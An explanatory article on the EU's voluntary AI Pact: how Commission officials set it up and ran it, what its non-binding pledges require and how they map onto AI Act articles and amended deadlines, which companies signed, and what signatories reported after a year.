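# The EU AI Pact: the officials who ran it, the companies that signed and those that did not

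## What the AI Pact is and which Commission officials ran it

The AI Pact is a voluntary scheme through which the European Commission, the EU's executive, helps organisations prepare for the EU's AI Act before its rules bind them. Any organisation can join the Pact's network and attend webinars about the law. Companies can also sign pledges, which have no legal force. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, announced the idea in May 2023, and a little over a hundred companies became the first to sign in September 2024. Press reports often confuse the Pact with the Code of Practice of July 2025, a separate text that providers of general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots) can use to show that they meet the AI Act.

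### A law that applies in stages

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases. The next level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or feeds into a decision to refuse someone a loan. These systems are legal, but the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, must meet strict requirements. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, also has duties. Most AI systems fall into the two lower levels, where the rules are light or absent. General-purpose AI models have separate rules.

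The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of it did not apply immediately. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) gives the original timetable. The prohibitions were to apply after six months, the governance rules and the obligations for general-purpose AI models after twelve, and nearly everything else after two years. The rules for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate were to apply after three years. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, has since moved some of these dates.

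Recital 179, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, gives lawmakers' reasons for applying the Act in stages. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Recital 179*, they brought the prohibitions forward because the risks were unacceptable and because early application could influence other proceedings, such as civil lawsuits. The high-risk rules came later because the authorities and the system for checking products had to be running first. Technology companies also needed time to adapt, and Liboreiro (2023), in *'We can't afford to wait'*, described the transition as a grace period for them.

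The Act applied in stages, so companies could sell or use high-risk systems for two years or more without meeting its requirements for them. Through the Pact, the Commission tried to get companies to do some of the work of complying during that time.

The AI Act encourages early compliance in only one sentence. *Recital 178*, which the Commission's help desk for the Act reproduces, invites providers of high-risk AI systems to begin complying voluntarily during the transitional period. The recital creates no legal duty and does not mention the Pact. It is also narrower than the Pact because it leaves out deployers. The Pact was the Commission's own initiative, and Breton announced it more than fourteen months before the Act entered into force.

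### The two pillars

The Pact has two parts, which the European Commission calls pillars. Pillar I is an open network that companies, non-profit organisations, academics and civil servants can join without making a pledge. The AI Office, the Commission body that helps carry out the AI Act, runs webinars on what the law requires. Members can share their internal policies and working methods, which the AI Office may publish if they agree. The AI Office also learns where organisations are struggling.

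Pillar II is for companies of any size, from the EU or elsewhere, that provide or deploy AI systems. A company joins by signing pledges, which the Commission calls "declarations of engagement". These describe actions the company is taking or plans to take, with a timeline, and may include targets that rise step by step. Every signatory accepts three core commitments and may add others from a list. The AI Office drafted the pledges and revised them after comments from members of the network. Companies can sign until the AI Act fully applies, and the Commission invites them to report publicly on their progress after twelve months.

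In December 2025 the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) put the Pact's network at 3,265 companies and organisations, of which a little over 230, or about one in fourteen, had signed pledges. A company that describes itself as a member of the AI Pact may therefore not have signed any.

### From Breton's announcement to the signing

The Pact began with a meeting in Brussels on 24 May 2023 between Breton and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the meeting, but the European Parliament and the member states had yet to start negotiating the final text. "Sundar and I agreed that we cannot afford to wait," Breton said in a statement that Foo (2023) reported for Reuters. He wanted to work with all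 AI developers on a voluntary pact ahead of the legal deadline, and urged the Parliament and the member states to finish the law before the end of the year.

How much Google agreed to that day is less clear. Liboreiro, writing for Euronews, described a joint commitment by Google and the Commission to draw up the pact. *Google asked to help with 'AI pact' by EU digital chief* (2023), a summary of Breton's official statement by the regulatory news service MLex, gives a more cautious account, in which Breton asked Pichai to help form the pact and noted that Pichai had committed to complying with EU rules. Both accounts rest on Breton's words. Google did not immediately reply when Euronews asked for comment.

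Breton's early description of the Pact was also more ambitious than what followed. According to Liboreiro, Breton told members of the European Parliament after the meeting that Europe needed an intermediate rulebook with the broad outlines of the AI Act, to offer "some elements of protection", such as labelling of AI systems, before the law applied. All major AI companies, European or not, were to take part. His plan was meant to shield the public from the newest systems, whereas the scheme that companies signed sixteen months later mostly prepared their own organisations for the law and was open to firms that only use AI.

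On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reuters that the company might leave the European market if it could not comply with the AI Act. He considered the draft over-regulation. OpenAI nevertheless signed the pledges in the first round.

Like Breton, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition and digital policy, wanted a stopgap. She also met Pichai, and called that day for a "voluntary agreement on universal rules for AI now", Foo reported. She pursued the idea with the United States, proposing a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies at a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023. Vestager told reporters there that the AI Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which she called "way too late", according to Blenkinsop.

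Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023) outlines the plan: non-binding international standards on risk audits, transparency and other matters, which the EU and the US would put to the leaders of the G7 group of large economies. Hersey (2023), in *EU-US plan for global AI code of conduct unveiled*, noted that the plan was separate from Breton's Pact. Later that year, the G7 leaders agreed a code for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* lists the transatlantic council among several forums where related talks took place. By the end of 2023, the Commission was therefore backing two voluntary texts for AI companies. The G7 code addressed developers worldwide and was separate from EU law, while the Pact made sense only as preparation for the AI Act.

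In November 2023, the Commission opened a call for interest in the Pact at an assembly of the European AI Alliance, a Commission discussion forum. The text of the call, the European Commission's *AI Pact*, said that interested organisations would meet in the first half of 2024 to exchange ideas for pledges. Once the EU had adopted the AI Act, the Commission would officially launch the Pact and invite "frontrunner" organisations to publish their first pledges. The Commission offered them a first-mover advantage and more credibility for their safeguards.

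Many companies responded, partly because expressing interest cost nothing. Kroet (2024) reported in *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law* that the number of interested companies had grown from 550 at the November call to about 700 by 1 August 2024. The Commission invited them to a September workshop to discuss a new draft with a broader range of commitments. Less than two months before the signing, Matteo Quattrocchi, head of EU AI policy at the IT company Cisco, told Kroet that Cisco supported the concept and was "looking into signing up", but was still waiting for full information about the Pact.

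On 25 September 2024 the Commission gathered companies in Brussels to celebrate the first signatories. Only about one in seven of the interested firms had signed. A spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that the Commission expected the list to grow.

### Why the launch date varies

Sources give different start dates for the Pact because it had several starts. *A view from Brussels*, by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dates it to 2023, when the Commission initiated the scheme. *Access Alert* (2023), by the policy consultancy Access Partnership, dates the Commission's unveiling of the Pact to the November 2023 assembly. The European Audiovisual Observatory dates the start to August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force. The call for interest helps explain the later dates, since the Commission had planned the official launch for after the Act's adoption.

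The Commission celebrated the Pact's first anniversary in December 2025, almost fifteen months after the signing event. It probably counts from the publication of the companies' commitments, since it invited signatories to report at an event on 15 December 2025, twelve months after that publication. IAPP dates the announcement of the first signatories to 4 September 2024, which is three weeks too early.

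### From Breton to Virkkunen

Breton, who had proposed the Pact, resigned on 16 September 2024, nine days before the companies signed it. His resignation had nothing to do with the Pact. In his published resignation letter, he alleged that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had asked France to withdraw his name for a second term and offered the country a more influential portfolio in return. The Brussels Times' *Commissioner Thierry Breton resigns over questionable governance* (2024) reports that the Commission declined to comment on the accusation.

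Von der Leyen gave Breton's internal market portfolio and related responsibilities to Vestager until the end of the Commission's term. The Council of the EU's *Rådets beslut om att inte ersätta en ledamot av kommissionen* (2024) explains that the member states did not replace Breton because less than two months of the term remained. Vestager, who had spent the previous year on a different voluntary code, therefore held the portfolio on an interim basis at the time of the signing. The Commission's press release on the signing does not quote her or any other commissioner.

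The Pact's outlook was poor for a few days. Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, reported in September 2024 that Breton's departure had put the Pact's future in question and that some companies were hesitant to sign, according to a summary in *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2024), a newsletter of eco, the German internet industry association. Digital policy as a whole was also uncertain, and Agence Europe's *EU tech ecosystem in limbo after Thierry Breton's surprise resignation* describes industry associations that preferred not to comment until they knew who would hold which portfolio.

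The Pact continued after Breton left. The signing took place in the autumn, as a Commission spokesperson had announced in August, and more than a hundred further companies joined over the next fifteen months. This was probably in large part because the same officials ran the AI Office after his departure, and by September the office had already drafted the pledges and consulted the network on them.

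The new Commission took office on 1 December 2024 and divided Breton's portfolio. Stéphane Séjourné, whom France nominated in Breton's place, received industry and the single market. Henna Virkkunen of Finland became executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, which made her politically responsible for the AI Office and therefore for the Pact. She still held the post in October 2026, when Uuk (2026) called her the EU's tech chief in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

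### The AI Office and its staff

The department between the commissioner and the Pact is the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), which includes the AI Office. The Commission announced the office's structure on 29 May 2024 and put Lucilla Sioli in charge (Kroet 2024, *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*). Sioli, an economist and an EU official since 1997, had until then been the Commission's director for AI and digital industry.

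The Pact is a small part of Sioli's job. *Lucilla SIOLI*, a biography published by IHI, an EU health research partnership on whose board she sits, describes her as responsible for coordinating the EU's AI strategy, for implementing the AI Act, and for research in fields such as healthcare and robotics. The AI Office also has enforcement work, supervising general-purpose AI models with full powers from August 2026. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports Virkkunen's answers to questions about whether the office has enough technical staff for that work.

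Sioli probably still directs the office in late 2026, but this is unconfirmed. The last dated public record of her in the post is *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), the transcript of an event that CSIS, a Washington think tank, held on 28 August 2025.

A lower-level unit, the one for AI regulation and compliance, appears to handle the daily work. Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy at DG CONNECT, took over the office's regulatory unit in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). By December 2025 Thierry Boulangé was its acting head. He spoke at that month's event in Brussels, according to *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary* (Lam, 2026), written by an employee of Jus Mundi, a French legal technology company that signed the Pact. Elinor Wahal, the unit's coordinator for stakeholder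 interaction, presented the signatories' results. Of the officials named in the sources, Wahal has the clearest link to running the Pact.

Virkkunen and Sioli seem to have said very little in public about the Pact. Lam's account mentions neither of them, and the Commission's anniversary article quotes no officials. The most direct official comment on the pledges came from a spokesperson, Thomas Regnier. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, he said in 2024 that the Commission urged all companies to sign but that the decision was theirs.

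## What a company promises when it signs

The EU AI Office (2024) issued the three-page pledge text in September 2024. Besides the three core commitments, it lists seventeen optional ones, ten for organisations that develop AI systems and seven for those that deploy them. The AI Office published a draft with the same structure in July. Organisations had until 21 August to comment on it, before a workshop on 4 September, according to Privacy World's *The EU Commission's Draft AI Pact* (2024), a post on a law firm's blog.

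### The three core commitments

Each signatory agrees to adopt an AI governance strategy, an internal plan for how it will use and control AI. The strategy is meant to "foster the uptake of AI in the organisation" and to work towards compliance with the AI Act. The first aim has little to do with safety, and a company that wants to use more AI would pursue it anyway. The AI Office set no minimum content for the strategy and did not require companies to publish it, so a short internal document would probably be enough.

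The signatory also maps, as far as feasible, the AI systems that it provides or deploys in areas the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as recruitment or credit scoring. This is probably the most useful of the three commitments, because a company cannot prepare for the high-risk rules until it knows which of its systems they cover. The mapping is also difficult, because the Commission's guidelines on classifying systems were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The first signatories therefore had to work largely from the Act itself. A company keeps this commitment by finishing the map, even if it changes none of the systems listed.

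The remaining core commitment is to promote AI literacy among staff and others who handle AI systems for the company. The company should consider what these people already know, where they will use the systems and whom the systems affect. A recruiter who reads a software-generated ranking of applicants therefore needs different training from the engineer who maintains the software.

### The additional commitments

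Several of the additional commitments concern risk. Developers can pledge to set up processes to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights over a system's whole life, and to adopt policies to reduce them. Deployers can pledge to map the risks to the fundamental rights of the people their systems may affect.

Developers can make three commitments about how they build and document a system. They can pledge to adopt policies to ensure good training and testing data, to build in automatic logging so that someone can later trace what the system did, and to tell deployers what the system can do, where it fails and how to use it properly. Both developers and deployers can pledge concrete measures for human oversight of high-risk systems.

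The largest group of pledges is about labelling. Developers can pledge to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, and to mark generated content with watermarks or metadata that software can detect. They can also pledge to give deployers the means to visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The AI Office defines deepfakes as generated or manipulated images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. Deployers can pledge to apply these labels and to tell people when they are interacting with AI.

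Two commitments for deployers concern people more directly affected by AI. A deployer can promise to give people a clear explanation when an AI system helped make a harmful decision about them. It can also promise to inform affected workers and their representatives when it uses AI in the workplace.

Most of the pledges have an obvious counterpart in the AI Act, although the AI Office did not put article numbers beside them. The table matches the main pledges to articles on the same subject and gives the dates on which those articles apply, as amended by the AI Omnibus. Where it shows two dates, the later one is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

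| Pledge | Who makes it | AI Act article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy among staff | Every signatory | 4 | 2 February 2025 |
| Map of likely high-risk systems | Every signatory | 6 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Identifying and reducing risks | Developers | 9 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Data quality | Developers | 10 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Logging | Developers | 12 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
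| Information for deployers | Developers | 13 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Human oversight | Developers and deployers | 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Informing workers | Deployers | 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Mapping risks to fundamental rights | Deployers | 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| Chatbot notices, marking and labelling | Developers and deployers | 50 | 2 August 2026 |
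| Explaining decisions | Deployers | 86 | 2 August 2026 |

A few pledges go further than the law. The Act requires providers to design chatbots that identify themselves as AI, and deployers to disclose deepfakes (European Commission, *Article 50*). A deployer that pledges to tell people they are talking to AI therefore takes on a duty that the Act gives to the provider, and a developer that pledges to supply labelling tools helps deployers with their duty to disclose.

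The gap is wider for fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* describes an assessment that is compulsory for public bodies, for private companies that provide public services, and for deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers are exempt, so one that pledges to map these risks promises something the Act does not require of it.

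The list also leaves out some of the Act's heavier duties. No pledge covers the technical documentation and quality management required of providers of high-risk systems, or the conformity assessment a system must pass before sale. Deployers don't pledge to keep logs for at least six months, suspend a system that seems dangerous or report serious incidents, which the European Commission's *Article 26* lists among their coming obligations.

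### How firm the promises are

The pledges are not legally binding. A signatory agrees only to make "best efforts to meet or contribute to" the core commitments, and the commitment to map AI systems applies only "to the extent feasible". The additional commitments have both limits and apply only "where relevant in light of future obligations". The pledge to reduce risks repeats the feasibility condition. The developer's logging pledge covers "all or certain AI systems", so the company can choose which systems to include.

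A company that cannot meet a commitment because of its place in the supply chain may instead declare that it will contribute as best it can. Signatories may take none of the additional commitments, or add some later. According to the European Commission, more than half took at least one in the first round, so the rest promised only the core three.

### Reporting without checks

Signatories agree to let the AI Office publish the commitments they intend to meet, and they agree to report on the outcome twelve months after that publication. The pledge text seems to require this report, but the European Commission later described companies as "invited" to report publicly. It said the report's main purpose was to provide insight and transparency.

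The Commission had earlier planned for companies to report on their progress "on a regular basis", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Calls on Industry to Commit to the AI Pact*. In July 2024 the plan for the pledges still included templates and monitoring schemes, as Privacy World noted. The final text has neither, provides for only one report, and does not specify what evidence that report should contain.

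The text also provides for no checks or sanctions, such as an audit, a complaints procedure or a rule for removing a company that ignores its pledges. A signatory that breaks its pledges risks its reputation if somebody notices, but breaches may be hard to notice because companies can describe "in general terms" how they intend to work towards their commitments.

Under the AI Act, the AI Office can make some company commitments legally binding, but not Pact pledges. The version of the AI Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives the office this power when it investigates a company it supervises, and allows it to fine the company for breaking those commitments.

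Soft wording made practical sense in 2024 because companies show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements largely by following technical standards, and those standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the signed version of the AI Omnibus, acknowledges that this delay, together with slow preparations by national authorities, made compliance more burdensome than expected. A company that promised full compliance in September 2024 would have committed to requirements whose technical details nobody had settled. Promising "best efforts" allowed companies to start on the parts they understood.

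The modest entry requirements also suited companies with little experience of AI regulation. A small firm could begin by listing its AI systems and training some staff, then add commitments as it learned more. Signatories did not need a high-risk system on the EU market, so a company could prepare before it built or bought one.

Judging by the text alone, the Pact asks for little that the law would not soon require. Most pledges restate a future duty in weaker terms, and those that go beyond the law are all optional. A company that already intended to obey the AI Act therefore gives up little by signing, and it gains what the European Commission calls "visibility and credibility" for its safeguards. This applies most to large companies with their own compliance departments, which would have had to map their systems before the deadline anyway. A smaller deployer that might otherwise have waited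 until the last month could benefit from starting earlier.

### General-purpose AI models are left out

The pledges cover AI systems, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, but not the separate duties for the general-purpose AI models underneath them. A footnote on the first page of the pledge text says that the codes of practice will mostly deal with the requirements for these models and that signatories "should not" include those requirements in their commitments.

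The difference between the Pact's pledges and the AI Act's requirements matters most for the leading AI laboratories. Under the Act, providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among these risks. OpenAI, which signed the Pact in the first round, could use it to promise watermarks on generated images or a notice that users are talking to AI. Signing did not commit OpenAI to do anything about whether its most capable model could help someone make a biological weapon or could act outside human control.

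The AI Office had a reason to separate the two subjects. The Act has its own rules for these models, and a second set of promises could have conflicted with the code that was to set out those rules in detail. But the code appeared only in July 2025, and the legal duties began that August. A laboratory in the Pact therefore had neither a pledge nor a duty in force under the AI Act on these risks for more than ten months after the first signing. The Commission could not penalise providers of general-purpose AI models until 2 August 2026, according to Stieffatre in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

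A company's signature on the Pact is weak evidence about how it handles dangerous model capabilities. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is more relevant, and a company can sign either without the other.

### How long a pledge lasts

Each pledge runs from the day the company submits it until the matching provision of the AI Act applies, when the legal duty is supposed to replace it. The pledges therefore do not all end on the same date.

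The literacy pledge was the first to end, because Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025, a little over four months after the signing event. Companies that joined the Pact after that date promised their best efforts at something the law already required.

Article 4 originally obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The European Parliament and Council concluded that this did not suit every company and particularly burdened smaller ones, as they explain in the recitals to the AI Omnibus. Since the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, companies have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee any level for any individual. The binding rule is now close to the pledge, under which companies only had to "promote" literacy.

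Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's guidance on transparency, and the labelling pledges ended that day. The AI Omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, so the marking pledge for those systems ended four months before the duty took effect.

The AI Omnibus affected the high-risk pledges most. It delayed the rules for stand-alone uses, including recruitment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products such as medical devices, it delayed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

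Because the pledges are tied to the Act's dates, these postponements automatically extended them by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and by a year for products. A company that signed in September 2024 expected its high-risk pledges on recruitment software to last just under two years, but they now last more than three. The reporting duty was not extended. The first signatories were due to report in December 2025, so the pledge text does not require them to report publicly on the two years that follow.

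Two pledges are harder to date. No single article requires a governance strategy, so that pledge probably lasts until the final high-risk rules apply in August 2028. The pledge to explain decisions corresponds to Article 86. *Deployer obligations*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, says this article gives people a right to a clear explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that seriously affects them. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the AI Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the right probably has little practical effect before then.

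A company's high-risk pledge may also end without a legal duty replacing it for the system the company had in mind. Under Article 111 of the Act, as amended, a system already on the market before the high-risk rules apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities have a narrower exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030.

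### An invented example: an employer with a CV-sorting tool

A hypothetical private logistics company with 2,000 employees buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The software firm is the provider and the logistics company is the deployer. The logistics company signs the pledges in September 2024.

The company must then make its best efforts to meet the three core commitments. It writes a governance strategy that makes one manager responsible for approving new AI tools. It lists the AI systems it uses and marks the CV tool as probably high-risk. While making the list, it finds another system that may also be high-risk, a program that allocates shifts according to workers' past performance. It also trains its recruiters to understand what the CV tool's ranking measures and when to distrust it.

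The company can stop there and go on using the tool as before. It may also add commitments for deployers. Under the one on human oversight, a recruiter might review every application the tool ranks low. The company could also pledge to explain to rejected applicants what part the tool played, to inform its works council, and to map the risk that the ranking disadvantages women or older applicants. For a private employer, this last pledge would go beyond the law.

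The company reports on its commitments in December 2025, twelve months after the AI Office publishes them. It can write that it has adopted a strategy, completed its map and trained 40 recruiters. It does not have to disclose how many applicants the tool ranked low or how often recruiters overruled it, and nobody verifies what it does disclose.

By then, the legal duty has replaced its literacy pledge. The pledges on the CV tool continue until 2 December 2027, when deployers' duties for such systems begin, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. From then on, the company would have to assign trained people to oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. But if the software firm makes no significant change to the tool's design on or after that date, the company can keep using it without taking on any of these duties.

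## Who signed and what they reported after a year

Stieffatre reports in *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* that the first group had 115 signatories. By April 2025, the list in the European Commission's *AI-pakten*, the Swedish version of its page on the Pact, had 193 names. The Commission counted more than 230 signatories in December 2025. Its page still gave that figure in late July 2026, although the list below it had 250 names by then.

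Nearly 80 companies signed in about the first six months, and fewer than 60 in the next sixteen. The European Commission wrote in December 2025 that new signatories were joining every week, but over the next seven months the list gained at most about twenty names, which is less than one a week. Some companies may have signed but not yet been listed, since the Commission warns that new names can take time to appear.

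Slightly fewer than 250 separate businesses signed, because some related companies have separate entries. PwC appears twice, through a German and an Italian company. IKEA Group and Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, both have entries, and so do the German AI developer Aleph Alpha and a research company that uses its name.

### The companies on the list

The table sorts some of the better-known names on the July 2026 list by their main business.

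| Kind of company | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, Aleph Alpha |
| Other software and hardware | SAP, Salesforce, Adobe, IBM, Cisco, Samsung, Lenovo |
| Telecoms | Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica, Vodafone, Telenor, KPN |
| Industry and energy | Airbus, Porsche, Scania, Iberdrola, Equinor |
| Banks and insurers | Intesa Sanpaolo, NLB, Allianz, Generali |
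| Consultancies and IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, PwC, Infosys, Wipro |
| Recruitment and staff software | Adecco, Workday, Beamery, Bullhorn |
| Testing and certification | DEKRA, DNV, BSI, AFNOR |
| Security, biometrics and surveillance | Palantir, Idemia Public Security, Corsight AI, Axon, Kaspersky |

Many of the remaining signatories are small firms little known outside their markets, such as KissMyButton and Yolo AI Technologies. A few are not companies in the usual sense, including a Czech lawyers' association for AI and Fundación Cartif, a Spanish research foundation.

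Only one signatory on the April 2025 list, The AI Solution Group, was missing in July 2026, and the Commission gives no reason. Few have left, probably because signatories have to do little to stay. The newcomers include the Norwegian energy company Equinor, the Slovenian bank NLB, the network equipment maker Juniper Networks, Brittany Ferries and the French arm of the Chinese phone maker Honor. No leading AI developer joined between the two dates, so Meta, Anthropic and others that had stayed out in 2024 were still absent.

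heise online's *Preparing for AI Act* called OpenAI's signature surprising because of Altman's earlier complaints about the law. It also singled out Palantir, the US data analysis company whose customers include armies and police forces, as a controversial participant. Biometric Update's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact* picked out three companies in the biometrics business from the first group: Idemia Public Security, Corsight AI, which sells facial recognition, and Amadeus, a travel technology company that owns the biometrics firm Vision-Box. Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company founded in Moscow whose antivirus software the United States banned in 2024, joined that November. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, came later.

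The pledge to map high-risk systems requires the most work from signatories in biometrics and recruitment. Many uses of biometrics count as high-risk, as does ranking job applicants, which is the business of several recruitment firms on the list. A small consultancy that uses a chatbot to draft emails has almost nothing to map.

Other signatories earn money when companies comply with the Act, so being on the Commission's list is also advertising for them. Credo AI, Saidot and Modulos sell AI governance software, while DEKRA, DNV and BSI test and certify products and management systems.

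### A group made up mostly of technology suppliers

According to the Commission's profile, 63% of the signatories are based in the EU, 23% in the United States and 14% elsewhere. These percentages do not cover the Pact's much larger open network.

The European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, a page of charts and short summaries, reports that 63% of signatories both provide and deploy AI systems, 18% only deploy them and 14% only provide them. The other 5% fall outside these categories.

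Of the signatories, 37% are in software, 19% in IT services, 13% in cloud services or telecoms, 12% in industry or energy, and 19% in other sectors. Nearly seven in ten are technology or telecoms businesses, so the Pact has reached companies that sell AI much better than those that only use it. When the Commission announced the first group, it also mentioned healthcare, banking, cars and aircraft, but few signatories come from those sectors. Banks, insurers and healthcare companies are probably mostly in the "other" 19%, although they make some of the decisions that the high-risk rules are meant to govern, such as who gets a loan.

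### Why they said they joined

Most of the public explanations are short and general. Sandro Gianella, OpenAI's head of policy and partnerships for Europe and the Middle East, said the company was "proud to support the Pact's core priorities", which he linked to its mission of providing safe technology. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, said its values and "ongoing efforts" already matched the aim of the AI Act. *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories* (Kroet, 2024) reports both statements. *EU targets smooth transition to AI Act with voluntary pact* reports that Nokia said its pledges underlined an "ongoing commitment" to responsible AI.

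Atlassian, an enterprise software company that signed in the first round, gave the more practical reason that its customers need to comply with the law. About a third of them are in Europe. A bank that buys software with AI features will want to know whether the supplier is ready for the AI Act, and the supplier's sales staff can cite its signature on the Pact.

heise online offered a less flattering explanation, noting that companies often join self-regulation schemes to avoid stricter rules and, above all, sanctions. This fits the Pact only in part. The AI Act was already in force when the first companies signed, so signing could not prevent it. Companies could still hope to influence the guidance, standards and amendments that would follow.

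### The results of December 2025

On 15 December 2025, at an event in Brussels, the AI Office presented what signatories had done in the first year. It had received 105 reports. The Commission saw the strongest progress on AI literacy, where companies had run awareness campaigns, set up training for particular jobs and written guidelines for everyday use. Many had adapted their existing processes for complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Lam, who attended for Jus Mundi, adds that companies found they needed teams from several disciplines to map their AI systems and assess the risks.

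The companies also reported difficulties. They wanted standards and guidance to arrive on time, found it hard to see how the AI Act fits with other laws, and worried about how regulators would treat future AI technology. Some struggled to make people inside and outside the company aware of the Act.

Only 105 of the more than 230 signatories sent a report, but much of the gap may be because many were not yet due to. Companies report about a year after joining, so only those that had signed by around December 2024 were due. Their number lay between the 115 signatories of September 2024 and the 193 of April 2025. If only companies that were due sent a report, between 54% and 91% of them did so. A rate of 54% would be poor for a scheme in which reporting is almost the only obligation, while 91% would be good.

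The Commission states that all signatories have started internal processes to meet the core commitments. But it had no report from more than half of them, and it does not explain how it knows what those companies did. Starting a process may also involve very little, since a company could do it by holding a meeting.

The Commission also stated in December 2025 that more than half of the signatories had gone beyond the core commitments, through measures such as human oversight, risk mitigation and the labelling of AI-generated content. It had said almost the same about the first group's promises in September 2024, so the later claim may also count promises rather than results. The page of charts adds to the doubt because it gives different examples for the same "more than 50%": contributing to a collection of training practices, helping start-ups and adapting GDPR tools.

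The seven webinars drew more than 36,000 views, which is evidence of interest in the AI Act. But they were open to the whole network, and a view could come from anyone, so the total is weak evidence about the companies that made pledges.

The Commission's published results leave out the information that would be most useful: how many companies finished mapping their high-risk systems, how many such systems they found, and whether any company changed or withdrew a system as a result.

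Every company on the April 2025 list should have reported by April 2026, which would bring the number that had reported to about 190. In July 2026, the European Commission's page listed 250 names but gave no new total and no second set of results.

### Two companies that published their own accounts

Signatories agreed to let the AI Office publish their commitments, but the Commission's list gives only their names. It does not show which additional commitments companies such as OpenAI and Palantir chose, or link to the companies' reports. Some companies have published their own accounts.

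Atlassian's *From Pledges to Practice* is one of the fuller reports. The company made the three core commitments and two others, on informing deployers and telling users when they are dealing with AI. Its main tool is an internal review in which a team writes down the purpose, risks and limits of an AI project. Atlassian has carried out more than 175 of these, and employees must complete one before getting access to the AI models the company builds its products on.

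Atlassian uses the reviews to stay out of the high-risk category, working with teams to redesign any project that might fall into it. It has also changed its terms to ban customers from using its AI for high-risk purposes, and its products remind users of the ban when they try. Some users do not understand why the software has blocked them and keep rewording the same request, or ask customer support for help.

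As one of its smaller changes under a transparency pledge, Atlassian rewrote the notice under its AI chat. The old notice read "Powered by AI. Content quality may vary." The new one, "Uses AI. Verify results.", is shorter and tells the user what to do.

Shlychkova and Fonarev give Kaspersky's account in *Going beyond the baseline*. The company introduced a mandatory online AI course for all employees, published guidelines for developing AI systems securely, and launched a course on the security of language models. It also ran workshops for small businesses in Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, which have little to do with preparing for an EU law. Shlychkova and Fonarev do not mention mapping the company's own high-risk systems, although that is one of the core commitments. Because the reports have no set format, a company can write at length about training and leave out the harder parts.

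### Would they have done it anyway?

Outsiders have looked more closely at a similar scheme in the United States. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the first seven of those companies what they had done, and found more evidence of technical steps such as watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting. Nobody appears to have scored the AI Pact's signatories in this way. Doing so would be harder because the Pact has 250 very different companies, vague commitments and few public reports.

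Even complete and honest reports would not show whether the Pact changed anything. That would require comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign, and the signatories were probably already the furthest ahead. Atlassian published the principles behind its reviews in 2023, before it joined. Kaspersky says that it has used AI for more than two decades and that its approach is based on its existing policies. Snap and Nokia presented their signatures as a continuation of work already under way.

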